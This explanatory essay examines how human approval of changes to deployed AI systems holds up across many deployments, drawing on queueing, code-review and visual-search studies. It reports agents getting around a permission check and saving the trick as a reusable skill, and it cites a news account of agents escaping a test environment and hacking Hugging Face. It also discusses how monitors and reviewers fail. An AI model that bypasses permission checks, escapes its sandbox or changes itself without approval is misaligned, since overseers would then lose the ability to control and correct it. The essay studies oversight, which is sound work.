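# Human approval of AI changes across many deployments

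## What it means for a person to have the last word on AI changes

Human approval of AI changes means that a named person decides whether a change to a working AI system may take effect. Organisations need a practice like this because AI systems usually change after delivery, and any of these changes can improve a system or break it. Developers retrain the systems, the organisations that run them rewrite their instructions and connect them to new databases, and some systems store notes and procedures that affect what they do later.

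The simplest arrangement has one system in one place and one person who checks every change. An invented hospital, for example, uses an appointment assistant, an AI system that answers patients' messages and books, moves or cancels their visits. The company that built the assistant and issues updates to it is the developer. The hospital is the operator, the organization that runs the system and is responsible for its use. The assistant as installed there, with the hospital's own settings and patients, is one deployment. Three times a week, someone proposes a change. The outpatient manager reads the proposal, tries it on a test copy, and approves or rejects it. She could review fifty a week, so three are no burden.

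### What can change, and who proposes it

A change here means any lasting alteration to a deployed AI system's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), prompts (the standing written instructions), memory, tools, permissions or workflow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, which find the same way around a permission check. The first uses the trick and keeps nothing. Only the second has changed in the sense that matters to a reviewer, because it stores the trick as a reusable skill. It earns a high score for the task and uses the trick again in later work, and a model trained on that work may inherit the shortcut.

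In the invented hospital, proposals might look like this:

| Part | Example of a change | Who might propose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining the model on newer conversations | Developer |
| Prompts | A line telling the assistant to offer telephone visits first | Operator, or the assistant |
| Memory | A stored note that the Tuesday eye clinic runs late | The assistant |
| Tools | A connection to the patient transport service | Developer or operator |
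| Permissions | Leave to cancel a visit without asking staff | Operator |
| Workflow | Urgent requests reach the assistant before a nurse | Operator, or the assistant |

A common update is a change that the developer issues to all deployments, and a local change applies to only one deployment. A self-generated change is one that the AI system itself proposes making to its own prompts, memory, tools or code.

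The parts are less separate than a table makes them look. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, cites a research system called Harness-Zero, in which behaviour that first depended on the software around the model ends up in the model's parameters. A reviewer who sees every prompt edit but no retraining could reject a behaviour in a prompt and still get it through retraining. Shajari also points out that an agent's permissions can become unsuitable even when the agent itself doesn't change, as when a trading agent tested in calm markets meets a severe disruption. Similarly, if the hospital merges two clinics, a booking rule that worked last month becomes wrong, but the manager receives no proposal that would alert her to the problem.

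### Five powers inside one word

When people call the outpatient manager the one who "approves changes", they may mean any of these:

- proposing a change;
- approving it, that is, giving the yes without which it cannot go ahead;
- vetoing it, that is, stopping a change that would otherwise go ahead;
- putting it into effect;
- altering the approval rules: which changes need a yes, whose yes, and by what test.

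Requiring a manager's approval for changes differs from giving her only a veto when she is away. If she goes on holiday for a week, changes that need her approval wait until she returns, while changes she can only veto all go through.

Gong and colleagues keep several of these powers apart in their formal description of self-improvement. An updater $U_t$ generates candidate changes from the system's current state $S_t$ and its recent experience. An evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice of one candidate, $\Delta_t^{\star}$. A commitment step $F_S$ then produces the next state:

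$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

In the formula, $U_t$ proposes a change, the evaluator $J_t$ approves it, and $F_S$ puts it into effect, but no step requires a person. The paper uses "loop closure" to describe how far a system performs these steps without outside intervention. It also allows for changes to $U_t$ and $J_t$ themselves. Anyone who alters the evaluator changes the approval rules without intervening in any individual decision, and if the revision draws on outputs that the evaluator picked earlier, its blind spots may deepen from round to round.

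Putting a change into effect needs its own entry because time passes between approval and installation. In Shajari's example, an agent is authorised to place a trading order under version 41 of its limits, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to tighter limits, version 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it anyway. Shajari proposes a check just before an action takes effect, which rejects anything authorised under an outdated version. The tests used a simulated broker and one trading setting, so they show little more than that engineers can build such a check. The same problem can easily arise with AI changes. For example, the manager approves a rule on Monday that sends knee patients to the east clinic, the clinic closes on Wednesday, and the IT department installs the rule on Friday.

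Final authority is the power to decide whether a change takes effect, with no one able to overrule or bypass the decision. A person can approve changes every day without having this authority. Suppose the invented hospital requires the manager's approval for every local change. Staff propose that the assistant cancel any visit that a patient fails to confirm. She refuses because many of her older patients never read the messages. A month later, the developer ships a common update with the same behaviour, and the hospital's contract lets common updates install overnight. The assistant starts cancelling visits, even though nobody has overruled her refusal. Her refusal would have been just as ineffective if the hospital's director had reclassified cancellations as a routine setting outside her review.

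So to determine who has the last word, one has to know who else can install a change and who can rewrite the rules, alone or (as the analysis of quorums and signing keys will show) together, as well as whose approval the rules require. Final authority is limited because it does not include the power to propose. A manager who only answers proposals can block bad changes, but she cannot bring about a good one that nobody proposes.

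### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated process date back to at least 1965. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds them in a review for NASA from that year by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A person is in the loop when nothing happens without that person, on the loop when the process runs by itself while the person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when no person takes part. For changes, a person in the loop has the power to approve, while a person on the loop can veto a change or stop it after it has begun to act.

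The main argument for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" is speed. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command, who told senators in 2020 that the human in the loop had to give way to a human on the loop so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance". The weakness is that the person watching has to notice when something goes wrong. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face. According to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, more than 1,200 agents were involved, and the developer did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack. This was a failure to watch what agents were doing, and no change was up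 for review, but an on-the-loop check of changes also depends on someone noticing the problem.

DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the US Department of Defense to stop using the "loop" terms, and two of his objections apply outside the military. The first is that the label depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but "on the loop" if it is only keeping speed and distance. Naming the process removes this ambiguity. Here, the loop runs from the proposal of a change to the moment it takes effect. The outpatient manager is in that loop for prompt edits even though she has no part in individual bookings. If the assistant writes notes to its own memory without asking, she is out of the loop for those changes, whatever the hospital's policy calls the arrangement.

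His other objection is harder to address. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify how much involvement is required, so a manager who clicks "approve" on a change she hasn't opened still counts as in the loop. How to make a sign-off, a named person's recorded approval of a change, more meaningful than that click is a separate question.

### Why keep a person there at all

Accountability is the reason organisations give most readily. The National Law Review's article holds that human accountability cannot be automated, and offers financial regulation as a model because financial regulators have long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they deploy. A named supervisor has a reason to check carefully. But naming a supervisor guarantees only that there is someone to blame, and if that person had no chance of understanding the change, the hospital has gained very little.

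Another reason to give a person the last word is that they may know things the system's records lack. The outpatient manager knows that the clerk who repairs failed bookings is on leave this month, which isn't in any log and makes this a poor week to try a new booking rule. This argument is strong for someone who works in the building but much weaker for a reviewer three hundred kilometres away, and it weakens as hospitals record more of what their staff know.

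Having the last word also includes the ability to refuse. Shajari observes that employees may be able and formally permitted to do something, yet hold back because it is wrong in the circumstances or breaches a professional duty. They also have jobs and reputations to lose. Software agents do not inherently have such stakes, and organisations cannot assume that an agent will recognise an exceptional case and limit itself. Shajari grants that some safeguards carry over to agents, such as the separation of duties between colleagues, which can become a requirement of independent approval. Shajari argues from how institutions work and offers no measurements. Developers can certainly build an automated reviewer that rejects changes, but they would need to test whether it rejects the ones nobody foresaw, and human reviewers need the same test.

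### The public demand for a human yes

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". It came from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together senior scientists and governance experts. The host organisation's report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present.

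The wording is stricter than it looks. "Able to" means the system must be incapable of bypassing the human, which is close to final authority, and "assistance" means a human must help with the work as well as approve it. The signatories specified that they meant both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater abilities. They did not settle whether an assistant that rewrites its own prompt has improved itself, or whose approval counts.

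IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting later in 2024, makes developers responsible for showing national authorities that their systems would not cross such red lines. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that by 2026 the IDAIS scientists' main concern was AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the challenges further ahead.

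Other groups took up AI self-improvement in 2026, and their demands differ. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would forbid designs that let a system improve itself autonomously, and calls for independent overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) asks for less. It opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement (AI that improves the means of its own improvement) without the means to monitor such systems and, if needed, halt them. In the older vocabulary, the Rome signatories asked for a person on the loop, rather than in it as the Beijing scientists had, so a developer could satisfy the Rome wording without prior approval of any change.

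Governments have been even less specific. The President of the Republic of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with Norway's prime minister on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at first, with the United States and China absent. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), its demands are that developers test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators, and none of it is binding. Three days after the launch, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect welcomed the call in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) but objected that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Their objection is that the companies whose changes are under review also hold the fifth power on the list above, the power to alter the approval rules.

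Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, argues that fear of recursive self-improvement is producing bad policy. It still insists that humans stay in control of AI development in fact as well as in name. The current dispute is over how much to restrict AI development beyond that requirement.

### What the single check silently relies on

According to an article in The National Law Review, most governance frameworks assume that a human can observe, evaluate and intervene. This holds in the one-hospital case, but only because of five ordinary, unstated conditions: there are few changes, and the person reviewing them has full context, enough time, the power to refuse a change, and a way to reverse it. If the same assistant spreads to 200 hypothetical hospitals, each with its own settings and habits, all five conditions weaken.

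Each hospital brings its own local changes, so the reviewer has many more to check in the same working week. Defence officials met this problem early with automated decisions. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on whether there would always be a human in the loop for every such decision: "I don't think that's possible anymore."

A central reviewer also has less context than local staff. The outpatient manager can walk down the corridor and ask why the eye clinic runs late, while the central reviewer sees a line of text from a hospital she has never visited. A cancellation rule that prevents empty slots at one hospital may strand older patients at another.

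How long a reviewer can spend on a change depends partly on who is waiting for it. A proposal for a single hospital can wait a few days with little objection. But when a shared update repairs a security flaw, each day of review leaves 200 hospitals exposed. The pressure to finish quickly therefore grows with the number of deployments, even if the change is no easier to understand.

Refusing a change has greater consequences when many deployments share it. A manager who rejects a local change disappoints a colleague or two. If she rejects a common update that the other 199 hospitals have accepted, her hospital may be left running a version that the developer no longer wants to support. A reviewer at the developer who blocks the update holds up every customer at once. Both may keep the formal right to refuse but find it practical to use less and less often.

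The problem that is easiest to miss is that a change becomes harder to undo when it reaches many deployments. With one deployment, rollback means restoring the previous version and telephoning the patients whose visits went wrong. Even then, it may be incomplete. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the source of an unsafe behaviour may leave effects already embedded downstream. For example, restoring the old prompt doesn't remove the notes that the assistant stored in its memory under the new one. Across 200 hospitals, staff will have made different local changes on top of the faulty update by the time anyone finds the fault, and the previous version may no longer fit any of them.

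## Counting the approvals as deployments multiply

Of the conditions that made the single check work, the small number of changes is the easiest to put into figures. The review load, meaning the hours of checking that a group of deployments creates each week, is

$$\text{review load} = D \times c \times t$$

where $D$ is the number of deployments, $c$ is the number of changes each one makes per week, and $t$ is the time one review takes. In the invented example, 200 hospitals each make 3 local changes a week, which comes to 600. A reviewer who checks 50 changes in a 40-hour week spends 48 minutes on each. The load is therefore 480 hours a week, enough to occupy 12 reviewers who do nothing else. The outpatient manager, with one hospital, had less than two and a half hours of it.

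Because the three numbers multiply, the load can rise steeply even if no new hospital joins. Suppose the assistant starts proposing one change a day to its own prompts or memory. Each hospital would then produce 10 changes a week instead of 3, and the 200 hospitals would need 40 reviewers. These changes are hard to plan for because human working hours don't limit how many the assistant can write. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a small interview study of software developers, one participant said that checking AI-written software by hand takes "three to four times as long" as generating it. At that ratio, an AI system that wrote changes without pause would keep three or four people busy. This is one person's estimate about code, and the ratio for a one-line prompt edit could be far higher, since the assistant can write the line in a second.

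### Why delay comes before the shortage

Twelve reviewers is a minimum, and an organisation that hired exactly twelve would have a growing backlog because proposals arrive unevenly. A single reviewer gets none on some mornings and eight on others, rather than one every 48 minutes. She can't use an empty hour on Monday to check a proposal that somebody will write on Thursday, so that hour is lost and Thursday's proposals have to wait. Proposals pile up unless she has enough spare time to clear each burst before the next.

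Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of changes that arrive in a week, $\mu$ the number she can check in a week, and $W$ the average time, in weeks, from proposal to decision. A new proposal finds on average $\lambda W$ others in the system, because that many arrive during the time each one stays. She needs $1/\mu$ of a week for each of them and the same again for the new one:

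$$W = \frac{\lambda W + 1}{\mu}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The delay depends on her spare capacity, $\mu - \lambda$, and it shoots up as that approaches zero. For one reviewer who can check 50 changes a week:

| Invented hospitals | Changes per week | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6% | 51 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 60% | 2 working hours |
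| 15 | 45 | 90% | 1 working day |
| 16 | 48 | 96% | 2.5 working days |
| 17 | 51 | over 100% | grows without limit |

The sixteenth hospital adds only three changes a week, but it makes everyone's average wait two and a half times as long. That is a long-run average, which a queue close to full capacity is slow to reach. The delay could take most of a year to build up, and by then perhaps nobody will connect it with the sixteenth hospital.

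The formula holds only if proposals arrive independently at a constant average rate and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the proposals in order, is never away, and works no faster when the queue is long, and that nobody withdraws a proposal because of the wait.

Some of these assumptions overstate the delay. If every review took exactly 48 minutes, the average time to a decision would fall to a little over half a day at 15 hospitals and about 1.3 days at 16, although the queue would still grow without limit at 17. Other assumptions understate the delay. For example, a shared update could break a booking rule at 15 hospitals, so that all 45 of the week's proposals arrive as repairs on Monday morning. The reviewer would then finish at midday on Friday, and the average repair would wait more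 than two days, even though the weekly total is unchanged.

With 200 hospitals, a thirteenth reviewer creates some spare capacity, but the delay still depends on how the thirteen divide the work. If each reviewer covers a fixed group of about 15 hospitals, the average time to a decision is 1.3 working days. If all thirteen share one queue, the average falls below an hour and a half, because someone is usually free when a burst of proposals arrives, but most proposals then go to a reviewer who doesn't know the hospital. Providing both fast review and reviewers with local knowledge costs an organisation much more than providing either alone.

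Reviewers can also reduce delays by spending less time on each change, without asking anyone. At 17 hospitals, a reviewer who cuts each review from 48 minutes to 40 can check 60 changes a week, and the average time to a decision drops to about half a working day. The problem would seem fixed on a chart of delays, but whether it is solved depends on what she used to catch in the eight minutes she cut, which a calculation of load cannot measure.

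### One decision for 200 hospitals, or 600 small ones

An update shared by all deployments doesn't seem to need more approvals as deployments multiply. If the developer approves it for everyone, one decision is enough whether 20 hospitals use the assistant or 2,000. Even a full week spent reviewing that update would be far less work than reviewing the local changes.

But that one decision has to be right in 200 different configurations. Suppose an update has a 99% chance of working at any given hospital, and faults at different hospitals are independent. The chance that it works at all 200 is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, and on average two hospitals will have a fault. Even at 99.9% per hospital, the chance that it works at all of them is only 82%. Real faults are not independent, since hospitals with the same setting tend to fail together, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show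 that a level of confidence that would satisfy one hospital's manager is too low for a reviewer who decides for all of them.

The 600 weekly decisions about local changes are mostly small, and a mistake harms the patients of one hospital, so an error is less serious than in a common update. But the reviewer has to stay attentive through hundreds of dull cases. If 80 hospitals copy the same prompt line from each other over a month, the line has the reach of a common update, yet reviewers have only considered it as 80 separate local changes.

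### How deployments drift apart

On the day the developer installs the assistant, all 200 copies could be identical, and a test on one would cover the rest. At three local changes a week, each hospital makes 156 in the first year. Just eight independent yes-or-no settings allow 256 combinations, so every hospital could have a different configuration. The copies also differ in memory, because each stores notes about its own clinics.

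Refusals also make deployments differ from one another. A hospital that declines the March update will lack it when the developer ships an April update that builds on it. If operators can accept or refuse each of ten updates, there are 1,024 possible versions, even without counting differences in local settings. So the power to refuse, which is much of the point of local approval, makes the next update meant for all deployments harder to check.

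Most of these differences are irrelevant to any particular update. Correcting a misspelt ward name has the same effect everywhere. But suppose the developer widens the range of messages that the assistant treats as urgent. At one hospital, urgent messages go to a nurse, who now gets a few more of them. At another, the assistant follows a local rule to book urgent requests into the next free slot, so the wider definition fills appointments that doctors were holding for emergencies. A reviewer who tests the update only on a copy of the first hospital's system will miss the problem at the second.

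Her test therefore covers only the hospitals that match the test copy in the parts the update affects. If hospitals that match in those parts are grouped together, a common update needs $k$ checks, where $k$ is the number of groups. For the misspelt ward name, $k$ is 1. In the worst case $k$ is 200, and one common update a week would require four reviewers on top of the twelve if each check took the usual 48 minutes. The developer can keep $k$ low by offering a short menu of local settings instead of free editing, though this would disadvantage hospitals with unusual needs. Either way, the reviewer needs an accurate record of every hospital's configuration to tell whether her test covers 200 hospitals or 20.

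### What software firms did when volume rose

Code review is the nearest measured case to approving changes to deployed AI systems. A programmer or AI agent submits a proposed edit to a program as a pull request, and a colleague examines it before someone merges it into the main version. The two tasks differ in that code reviewers usually work for the same firm as the author, have automated tests to help them, and many of them maintain one shared program rather than 200 diverging copies. But software firms keep detailed records, and AI tools have recently given them far more to review. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the code-hosting site GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

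*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of a single organisation. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using the AI tools at different times, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first use, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

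The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a smaller rise to AI use, to about 1.46 times the earlier level. They are more confident of the direction than of the size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

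Across the company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. The pattern of review changed as follows:

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
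| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These are shares of a total that had tripled, so the counts look different. The number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, since 32% of the new total is about nine times 11% of the old one. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that left the reviewer with nothing to say. Still, it looks as though each reviewer could comment on only a fairly fixed number of pull requests, and the extra ones were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

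In the queueing formula, delay grows without limit once arrivals exceed capacity. That didn't happen here because the company sent more work to AI reviewers and, late in the period, began to approve some pull requests automatically. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster". Human review had slowed down, with AI-written pull requests taking about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging.

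The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, stayed flat or declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but say they can't rule out other problems. Reverts and quick fixes don't capture outages, defects that surface late, or code that is hard to maintain, and the company may have put its "created by AI" label on safer changes. The review figures also describe one company over time, with no comparison group, and the researchers regard its enthusiasm for AI and unlimited tool budgets as unusually favourable conditions.

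A flat revert rate is also less reassuring when volume rises, because the number of reverts still grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. In a hospital, the number of faulty booking rules in use matters more to patients than the proportion. Reverts also leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

Some organisations require human review of every pull request. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites guidelines to this effect from the software-security foundation OWASP and the Debian operating system project. An organisation with that rule has to add reviewers, accept delay or take in fewer changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes how Ghostty, a terminal program, does the last of these by automatically closing pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.

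### Thinner review, or slower review

Public code repositories offer a partial check on whether human review is disappearing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, but much of that figure comes from the kinds of project where agents are active. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of people's.

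In these shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests by agents and 31% of those by humans, but the form of their involvement differed. Among pull requests that were reviewed, only 8% of the agents' had human reviewers alone, compared with 25% of those by humans. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans. Duma and colleagues warn against treating such activity as a measure of human oversight. Their category for the remaining human comments is also broad, and includes remarks as slight as "thanks".

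The broadest evidence points towards slower review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, using differences in when firms adopted AI tools to compare them before and after adoption. After firms brought in coding agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The average time in review rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Only part of the firms' gains in coding reached their finished software. By March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), 80% of the firms had some AI review tool, but AI wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in about 11% of pull requests.

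Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with data to August from 655 firms. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the software writer Woodruff (2026) reports the revision's findings that pull requests rose 35.7% after agents arrived and the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. Firms responded by moving people to review, where estimated labour grew 43.4% while labour on coding fell. Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. Woodruff withdrew his claim from a few days earlier that most teams under this pressure turn review into a rubber stamp. He adds that the paper has not been peer reviewed, that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to outages.

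Review became thinner at one company, but across hundreds of firms it typically became slower and more thorough. The size of the increase in pull requests probably explains part of the difference. A firm with about a third more pull requests can move enough people into review to keep up, but the company that He and colleagues studied had three times as many, under a target that rewarded merging. If that explanation is right, the invented hospitals are in the more worrying position, because a reviewer who goes from one hospital to sixteen has sixteen times as many local changes to check.

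Moving more people into review helps only to a point, because new reviewers must first learn the system. Woodruff reports that in the revised data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. For the same reason, thirteen hospital reviewers could not share one queue and expect the same quality of check. Reviewers are also hard to replace with machines. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means that extra AI effort adds little unless human effort also grows.

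That gives firms a strong financial reason to hurry their reviewers. In a simulation from the revised paper, reported by Woodruff, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Better tests and smaller changes could provide some of that speed. Approving more changes automatically could too, and the recorded time to approval would fall in either case.

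## How reliably people catch a bad change

A reviewer who shortens her checks to clear a backlog may catch fewer bad changes. Two rates measure how well she reviews. Her detection rate is the share of bad changes she refuses, and her false refusal rate is the share of good changes she refuses. Calculating either rate requires knowing which changes were bad, and approval records alone don't show that.

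Suppose that 6 of the 600 changes the invented hospitals make each week are bad. Reviewers with a detection rate of 90% and a false refusal rate of 3% would stop about 5 of the bad ones, and would also refuse about 18 of the 594 good ones. They decide correctly 97% of the time, yet more than three-quarters of their refusals are mistakes. If $p$ is the share of changes that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false refusal rate, the share of refusals that are right is

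$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

When $p$ is 1%, reviewers refuse more good changes than bad ones, even though $f$ is small and $d$ is large, because there are 99 times as many good changes. If 10% of changes were bad, 77% of the same reviewers' refusals would be right.

### What mistaken refusals teach a reviewer

Each of the twelve reviewers would refuse about two changes a week and see a bad one about once every two weeks. She would hear about her mistaken refusals quickly, because a hospital whose sensible change she blocked has good reason to complain. A bad change that she approved might not be discovered for months, and perhaps nobody would trace it back to her. So she would learn from experience mostly that she refuses too much.

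The natural response is to demand stronger evidence before refusing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, shows what that costs. It separates sensitivity, $d'$, which is how well she can tell bad changes from good ones, from her criterion, $c$, which is how much evidence she requires before she refuses. With $H$ for the detection rate, $F$ for the false refusal rate, and $z$ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

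$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Rates of 90% and 3% give a $d'$ of about 3.16. If she keeps that sensitivity and only raises her criterion, the invented hospitals get these results:

| False refusal rate | Detection rate | Good changes refused per week | Share of refusals that are right | Bad changes let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 18 | 23% | 31 |
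| 1% | 80% | 6 | 45% | 63 |
| 0.3% | 66% | 2 | 69% | 106 |
| 0.1% | 53% | 0.6 | 84% | 147 |

The reviewers in the bottom row let through nearly five times as many bad changes as those in the top row. They still look best by the measures an office is likely to keep, because they annoy almost nobody, most of their refusals are right, and they make fewer mistakes in total. Raising the criterion would be sensible if both kinds of mistake did equal harm, but delaying an improvement usually does a hospital far less harm than a rule that strands its older patients. The exact figures depend on the assumption that the evidence for good and bad changes follows two bell curves of equal width.

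### Rare faults are easy to miss

People who search for rare things seem to raise their criterion in this way. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for targets that were either common or rare. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The rate of bad changes in the invented hospitals is also one in a hundred.

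Training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this effect in security staff as well. In the test, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were scarce again.

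A study of breast cancer screening came closer to ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. Cancer is rarer in the clinic, but that may not explain the whole gap, since a laboratory session also lacks the interruptions and consequences of clinical work.

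Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from a harmless object, showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The shift was larger where searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. The true average could be smaller, because small studies found the biggest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The researchers also obtained usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

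People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they inspect fewer objects in each image, and other experiments found that they decide sooner that no target is present. Someone reviewing AI changes might similarly read a proposal's summary and skip the attached settings file.

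The frequency of each kind of fault may matter more than the overall frequency of faults. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening, and found that detection fell as items became rarer, following the logarithm of their frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the invented hospitals, 0.15% of the 600 weekly changes is about one change a week. Wrong telephone numbers might turn up often enough for reviewers to stay alert to them, but a given reviewer might get only one booking rule in several years that shuts out patients who need an interpreter.

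All of these experiments used images, and reading a proposed prompt is a different task, so the effects may not be the same size. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of people watching for something to happen. A proposed change also stays on the screen, and having time to look does not protect people from missing rare targets.

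### Fatigue from repeated approvals

The rarity of bad changes can mislead even a fresh reviewer, and fatigue builds up as she makes one decision after another. Evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people answer those requests.

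A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the experimenters were studying. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

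Only 143 testers refused the dangerous command, a detection rate of 13.6%. About 17% of testers refused it when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so chance alone would rarely move the overall rate by more than about two percentage points. The drop within sessions is harder to interpret. People who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the drop may reflect who gets that far rather than how tired they are.

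Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, about 5%, so they did even worse on the commands where a second check would have been most useful.

If the invented reviewers caught 13.6% of bad changes, they would stop fewer than one of the six bad changes each week. But the figure may not apply directly to them, for several reasons. Anthropic published the experiment to justify making the automated reviewer its default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people do badly. Anthropic reports no false refusal rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and either could reach any detection rate by refusing more. The testers also had no stake in the project, and a dangerous command could not have harmed anything they owned.

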